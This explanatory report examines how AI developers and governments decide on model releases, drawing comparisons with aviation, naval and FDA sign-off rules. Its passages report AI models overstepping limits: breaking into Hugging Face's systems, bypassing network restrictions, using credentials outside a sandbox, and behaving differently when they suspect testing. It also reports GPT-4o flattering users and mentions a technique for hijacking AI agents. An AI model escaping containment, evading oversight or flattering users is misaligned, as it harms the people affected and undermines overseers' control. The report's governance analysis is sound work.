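Precautions further complicate the comparison. Suppose a form rates a night flight as high risk, and the commander approves it after adding a second aircraft and a more experienced pilot. If the flight goes well, the score may still have been right about the original plan. The commander's decision should be compared with a new score for the revised plan, which many units would not have. The stronger bail judges similarly released people on condition that they got drug treatment or counselling. The judges' success may have come partly from reducing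 the risk and partly from predicting it better.

The broken-leg argument also supports restrictive overrides more than permissive ones. A single fact, such as a cracked hull or a pilot who hasn't slept, can make a trip too dangerous. It is much harder to think of one fact that would make a high-risk trip safe, because the other hazards would remain. Where such a fact exists, it usually corrects an entry on the form. If the fog behind a red rating has cleared, the crew can score the flight again instead of overriding the score.

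## How do AI developers decide whether to release a model?

AI developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, senior managers decide what to do about the results, and the board may review their decision. Most of this happens in private, so outsiders know much more about the companies' rules than about how any one decision was made.

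AI developers usually compare test results with a capability threshold rather than adding up a score. The threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers can still release a model that crosses it if the people in charge judge the safeguards good enough.

### OpenAI: from test results to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well.

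GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. In early August 2026, before Astra's release, the company said the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and paused some work on it. After more tests, the company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

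Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, then reviews the test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, accepts or rejects that advice and makes the go/no-go decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Astra's Critical rating changed the terms of its release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

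In 2025, OpenAI gave up a named level of residual risk at which it would always refuse to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while High and Critical describe what a model can do before safeguards are counted, so comparing the labels directly can make the change look larger than it was. OpenAI's leaders now judge case by case whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

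OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. According to Fortune, AI safety and security experts were divided over the 2025 changes, and several praised the company for publishing its rules at all.

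### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* added that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that OpenAI had largely set in 2023.

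A release review could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model. The company has since put more effort into deciding when to train and test its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind.

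On 20 September, another model bypassed its network restrictions through a configuration fault and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, says the company then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research, internal use by employees, and external release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it's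 hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The November post is vaguer than the framework about who checks these reviews. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This could mean only that routine decisions during research don't need the group's review. The wording matters much more for a major release, because unless review is a "must", a manager could decide that a model doesn't need the group's attention.

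*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which does the assessments, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic: a promise that now depends on rivals

Anthropic used to commit "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July edition (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

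Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is plausible, but several companies could make it at once, each citing the others as its reason to continue. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the loss of the unilateral commitment in a list of criticisms, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos.

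The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations that involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses a threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
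| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs | When it has caught up |

Neither rule applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy doesn't require it to.

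### Who signs at Anthropic

Experts on Anthropic's staff write a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterward, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

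A different rule applies when Anthropic justifies a risk by pointing to its competitors. For example, if a new model could help someone make a dangerous weapon but three rival models already could, Anthropic might argue that releasing its own would add little to the danger. If this kind of argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the February edition, describes the requirement as applying when a decision rests partly on such an argument. Under the July wording, someone must first decide whether the argument's role was "major".

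Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so it releases many models between reports. It publishes a separate risk analysis with a new model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed. One of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties is to approve release decisions between reports.

Anthropic must have outside experts review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers and can also ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and its managers may already have acted by then.

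Anthropic can also change the requirements. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be right, but Anthropic loosened the standard about a week before the company first had to meet it for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Other changes have added checks. The Trust gained its powers over outside review in April 2026, according to the version history from Anthropic (2026).

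### How Anthropic judged one threshold

Applying a capability threshold can take a lot of judgement. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

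In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined the unredacted figures and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that they implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. Measurements of AI progress are nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two.

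METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at that date. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

On 9 November, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general use, blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Releasing two versions let Anthropic accept different risks for different users instead of making one go/no-go decision for everyone.

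METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic also ran over 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of both new versions than in that of any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour under observation. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

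Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the research threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold as a company, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

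The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the judgement about Mythos 5.2. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a later internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He calls Anthropic's borderline ratings "a function of vibes", but accepts that most of them lead to good decisions.

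A different answer would probably not have stopped the release. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to tighter security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and, for heavily redacted reports, outside review. Anthropic would have to delay a model only in the two situations in the table above.

An early warning is still useful because this kind of acceleration is hard to see as it happens. Anthropic disclosed in an investor document on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

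### Google DeepMind: approval by a company council

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a company governance body, such as one of Google's internal safety and compliance councils, finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

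Google leaves the decision to a council, while OpenAI and Anthropic name individuals. A council may be harder for one impatient manager to overrule, but it also obscures who is responsible if the decision turns out badly. Google also warned in the February 2025 edition that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
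|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with criticism from colleagues | Teams that write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or an appointee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Who else can block | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | No outside body |
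| How requirements can loosen | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Most duties to delay depend on what competitors do; the board can amend the policy | Adoption may depend on the rest of the industry |

### Good metrics and a bad feeling: GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an explanation in early May.

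The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery to measure the problem. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable metrics and later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the flattery was a training change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people often reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

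OpenAI released the update because its scores were good, although some experienced testers had doubts. The decision was permissive, but it did not override the measurements. It was closer to a crew sailing on a green risk total despite an odd engine noise. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over poor behaviour even when the metrics look good. That will catch more bad updates, but it will also delay some good ones. OpenAI's account covers one case in which the testers were right and doesn't show how often similar doubts turn out to be unfounded.

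The capability thresholds played no part in this decision, because flattery isn't one of the dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks.

### Caution under uncertainty: ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI prepared to release ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company's test for a High rating was whether a model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met this test, but treated it as High as a precaution and applied the safeguards for that level.

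OpenAI released the product when it announced the rating. Its caution affected the safeguards but not the launch date. Similarly, a commander may rate a mission above its worst hazard and then approve it with extra precautions. It is easy to handle doubt this way when the safeguards are ready. If they had not been, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the launch and finding reasons for a lower rating.

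In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but found it increasingly difficult to be confident of this. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

### Held back: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the press, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

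OpenAI's November post gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The post confirms the delay and the broad reason for it, but the details of the failed tests come from the press. Holding back the model was also a stronger form of caution than the ChatGPT agent rating, because OpenAI gave up a launch.

Outsiders have a harder time checking a delay than a release. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment work first, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

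Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. But it notes that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing makes the delay fairly credible, though not the claim that the delay made the next model safer.

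### What governments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the release decision most directly. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories must define in advance how much large-scale risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if they judge that its risks are within those limits. The companies set the limits and make the judgement themselves, but must report both to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses.

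American state laws mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model when they release it, and notify the state of serious incidents. It sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

The law holds a company to a document that the company writes itself, so it matters which document that is. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from its main policy. Calvin claimed, among other criticisms, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding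 on the internal use of its models.

| Rule | Effect on the release decision | Effect on disclosure and checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | Reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Indirect: the company must follow its own framework | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Indirect, as in California | Published safety plans and incident reports |
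| Illinois's SB 315 | No approval before release | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal effect; signatories promise internal controls and a board committee | An outside auditor |

A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. A board committee and an outside auditor could influence a release if the company listened to them, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

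### Proposals to let someone else say no

The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for stronger common rules. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and independent testing. He would also let regulators block a commercial release, or even internal training and use, if they found the risk unacceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents these measures as a minimum. The effect of this blocking power would depend on the evidence regulators needed before using it. Calvin had earlier criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress for setting that requirement extremely high.

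OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI wants shared limits on capability, and each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its model exceeds a limit. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Because the limits would apply to every company at once, they would also address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone.

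OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

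## Which sign-off rules carry over from operations to AI release?

AI developers already use some of the sign-off rules that air crews, ship crews and chemical plant operators use, and critics want them to adopt more. Each rule works only under certain conditions, which AI releases don't always meet.

| Rule | Purpose | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a higher rank as risk rises | Brings in someone with more resources and a wider view | A senior person with less to gain from going ahead |
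| Limits nobody may waive | Take the decision away from people under pressure | A measurement that people trust |
| Written reasons | Let other people check the argument | A reader who can reject it |
| A safety officer outside the schedule's chain of command | Protects safety advice from deadlines | Access to information and the power to object |
| A protected channel for dissent | Gets doubts to the person who decides | Staff who don't fear for their jobs |
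| Expiry dates and a running count for waivers | Stop exceptions from becoming normal | A stable requirement |
| Re-scoring when conditions change | Keeps the assessment up to date | A way to stop or change course |
| Later review of overrides against results | Shows whose judgement to trust | Records of many decisions and outcomes |

Hardly anyone has measured whether these rules prevent accidents. The evidence for most of them comes from accident investigations and from other fields.

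### Approval by a higher rank

Passing a decision upwards helps most when the senior person is under less pressure to go ahead. A general who reviews one night training flight has little stake in whether it goes ahead. The chief executive of an AI company may have a larger stake in a flagship release than anyone else there, so the rule is weakest for the largest decisions. The board is the next level up, and according to the Dutch Tweakers news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

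The rule fits training runs better, because a developer starts many of them and lower managers can approve the routine ones. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run, and that any of them could veto it.

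Giving several people a veto catches more serious flaws but also stops more safe runs. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw. At least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If each would wrongly stop one safe run in ten, together they would stop about 27% of safe runs. Reviewers who read the same document will probably make the same mistakes, so both figures would be lower in practice.

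A veto may also change who gets the job. A company might appoint someone unlikely to use it instead of a difficult adviser who would have found more problems.

### Limits nobody may waive

An air ambulance manager can't waive the weather minimums, and a welder can't start work when the gas reading is too high. People on site can check both limits with an instrument. Limits work less well when people don't believe in them. For example, airline crews still land from nearly all unstable approaches.

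Dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder to measure than gas. For example, METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI wants to base shared limits partly on perplexity, but InfoCom reports that the company's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also suggests that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That is closer to what a safety limit should protect, but someone would still have to design a test for it.

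Limits on how developers work are easier to check. OpenAI now believes that training its most advanced models responsibly means giving them no live internet access, and an engineer can test whether a connection exists. OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

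This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the night before *Challenger* flew, it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the launch. Under the September guidelines, affected runs should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Someone could still acknowledge the alert and let the run continue, so the automatic pause protects against neglect more than bad judgement.

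A false alarm here does limited harm, because a paused run can usually resume. But OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

### Written reasons and safety cases

In the 2017 Army accident, the briefing officer mentioned the fatal hazard but didn't write it down, so the final approver never learned of it. A written argument would have helped there, although nobody has shown that writing down reasons improves decisions in general.

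The most developed form of written argument is the safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this model isn't secretly working against its developer", and sets out the evidence for it, whereas a risk form lists and scores hazards.

Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models, is checking an argument of this kind at OpenAI. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

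- Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer.
- Strong tests did not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The fourth claim supports the second and third, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning, a clean record may just mean that nobody noticed the attempts. This layout shows a reviewer where to look first, which a total score would not.

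OpenAI's September guidelines ask for a safety case before each major reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment, so they leave out the release decision. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is, but still wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about the habit of listing known risks, since a list omits any risk its writers didn't imagine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls on AI researchers to rethink the foundations of their safety cases, drawing on fields that have used them for longer.

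The larger problem is that the people who read the safety case may have a conflict of interest. OpenAI wants the research managers responsible for a run to be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but they presumably also get credit for finishing the model. A safety case that only the company's own managers can reject falls well short of the public approval that Green wants for government algorithms.

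### Independent safety staff and embedded evaluators

NASA gave its engineering and safety authorities a separate line of management after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. AI companies have mostly not done this. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026 under a vice president who reports to the chief research officer. If this is right, OpenAI's safety staff answer to the executive in charge of developing the models.

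Anthropic and OpenAI have instead promised to bring in outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees:

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
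| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment is undecided |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against the company | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
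| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted.

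Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator.

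OpenAI's agreements, signed in November, are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. Thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the company picked good partners and the work could lead to something broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up to the first project in early 2027 that would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

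Outsiders can find security flaws that a developer misses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two new ones in ChatGPT agent. The testers first thought nobody could exploit these flaws. Later they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

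None of the embedded evaluators can stop a release. NASA's technical authorities can withhold their agreement to a launch, and an attendant outside a confined space can order everyone out. METR can only publish what it finds, perhaps after the company has acted. Publication may embarrass a developer into caution, but it is a weaker check than either of those powers.

### A protected channel for dissent

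Engineers' objections to launching *Challenger* never reached the senior officials responsible, but NASA's Administrator had the objections to STS-121 in writing before it launched. OpenAI's September guidelines include written dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain how. The exercise takes little effort and doesn't depend on an accurate test, so it should carry over to AI easily.

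It does depend on employees feeling safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had removed contract terms that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back their stock options. But in 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in. Thezvi writes that the stated reason was some kind of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now be less willing to talk to an evaluator.

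Private interviews would help, and METR has asked developers to allow them. Under OpenAI's more restrictive agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

### Waivers that run out

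Each of the Navy's waivers in Japan had a plan and a signature, but the total was a warning sign, as expired certifications became much more common within two years. The increase would have been harder to ignore if the rules had required every waiver to end on a fixed date and someone to count them.

AI developers can avoid needing a waiver by amending the requirement, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard about a week before it first had to meet that standard. An amendment may be sensible, but it has no end date and doesn't appear in a count of exceptions. Developers could treat any loosening shortly before a release as a temporary waiver, with a named owner and a date when the old requirement returns.

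A count also needs enough cases to show a trend, and a company makes only a few major releases a year. Counting exceptions for research jobs is more promising. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI could record any jobs that resumed without meeting the new standard and how long each exception lasted.

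### Re-scoring after a change

The Calabasas pilot's risk form was out of date by the time he reached the cloud. The U.S. Navy now checks each ship's crew, training and equipment before its first voyage after maintenance, because the ship's state may have changed in the yard.

An AI model's risk changes in much the same way when the model gets new tools or more users. OpenAI's safety reviews at each new stage can catch these changes. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment test before wider use by its own employees.

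The assessment can also go out of date even when the model has not changed. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users will eventually get a model to do. A developer should therefore expect the first weeks of public use to reveal abilities its tests missed, and should score the model again.

OpenAI has described doing something similar with a model that worked on long tasks. After several incidents, the company paused the model's internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that models with better results on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's own finding, but the method is sound and resembles what GAO wanted the National Guard to do with its accident data.

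### Overrides and results: a comparison with drug approval

Under the last rule, organisations should check whether their overrides turned out well. AI developers don't routinely publish their safety advisers' recommendations, so outsiders can't even count how often a chief executive rejects one.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, is an example of what such a count can reveal. The FDA can ask a committee of independent experts to vote on a product, usually in public, and then make its own decision. A chief executive's position is more like the FDA's than a pilot's, because the FDA weighs expert advice about a new product that millions of people may use.

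*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and 75% of those departures were more restrictive than the committee had recommended. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict this in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA followed 88% of votes, and that when it disagreed about a new drug, it had usually approved the drug after the committee voted against it.

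The two studies covered different products and years, but much of the conflict comes from when the researchers stopped counting. The earlier study followed each decision for one year. Daval and colleagues counted at one year and again in November 2022:

| New drugs | Approved despite a negative vote | Not approved despite a positive vote | Share of departures that were restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
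| One year after the vote | 8 of 66 | 22 of 149 | 73% |
| November 2022 | 20 of 60 | 5 of 147 | 20% |

(The later totals leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

Most of the apparent refusals were delays. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have appeared in that time, so some of these approvals may not have overridden the advice. An AI developer that delays a model by two months would likewise look restrictive in the first month and permissive a year later. A useful record would need to show what changed during the delay.

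High agreement also doesn't prove that the advisers had much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the FDA or may just predict what it was going to do. The agency can avoid a public disagreement by not consulting a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and it rarely went back to a committee before approving a drug that the committee had voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets this as an effort to protect the agency's reputation. Daval and colleagues mention cost and the pandemic as possible reasons for the fall in meetings, and their figures don't establish a motive.

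Requiring an AI company's chief executive to explain any departure from the safety advisers' advice would therefore do little unless there were also a rule for when to consult them. The FDA's tendency towards caution in the first year may not carry over either. The agency earns no profit from a drug and takes much of the blame for a harmful one, while an AI company earns revenue from each model it releases.

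### Where the comparison with operations breaks down

An air force can eventually calculate an accident rate because it flies thousands of similar flights. A developer that has made 20 major releases without a catastrophe can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a risk as high as 14% per release. That figure holds only if the releases are alike, but each new model has abilities that the last one lacked. Developers can learn faster from smaller events, such as a model's attempts to leave its sandbox, if those events have similar causes to the disasters they hope to prevent.

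The people at risk are also different. A pilot who ignores the weather is aboard the aircraft, and NASA asks its astronauts or their representative to consent to risks to their lives. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nearly all of the victims would have had no part in the release decision. Sharing the danger gives a crew a reason for caution that an executive mostly lacks, though it didn't stop the Black Hawk pilot from flying into cloud.

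How easily a developer can undo a release depends on its form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between offering a model through the developer's own service and publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI was able to begin withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. It could not have withdrawn published weights, since anyone who had downloaded them could keep using and modifying them. Re-scoring the risk after weights are published loses most of its value, so publishing them calls for stronger evidence beforehand than a hosted release does. Some harm from a hosted model is also permanent. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

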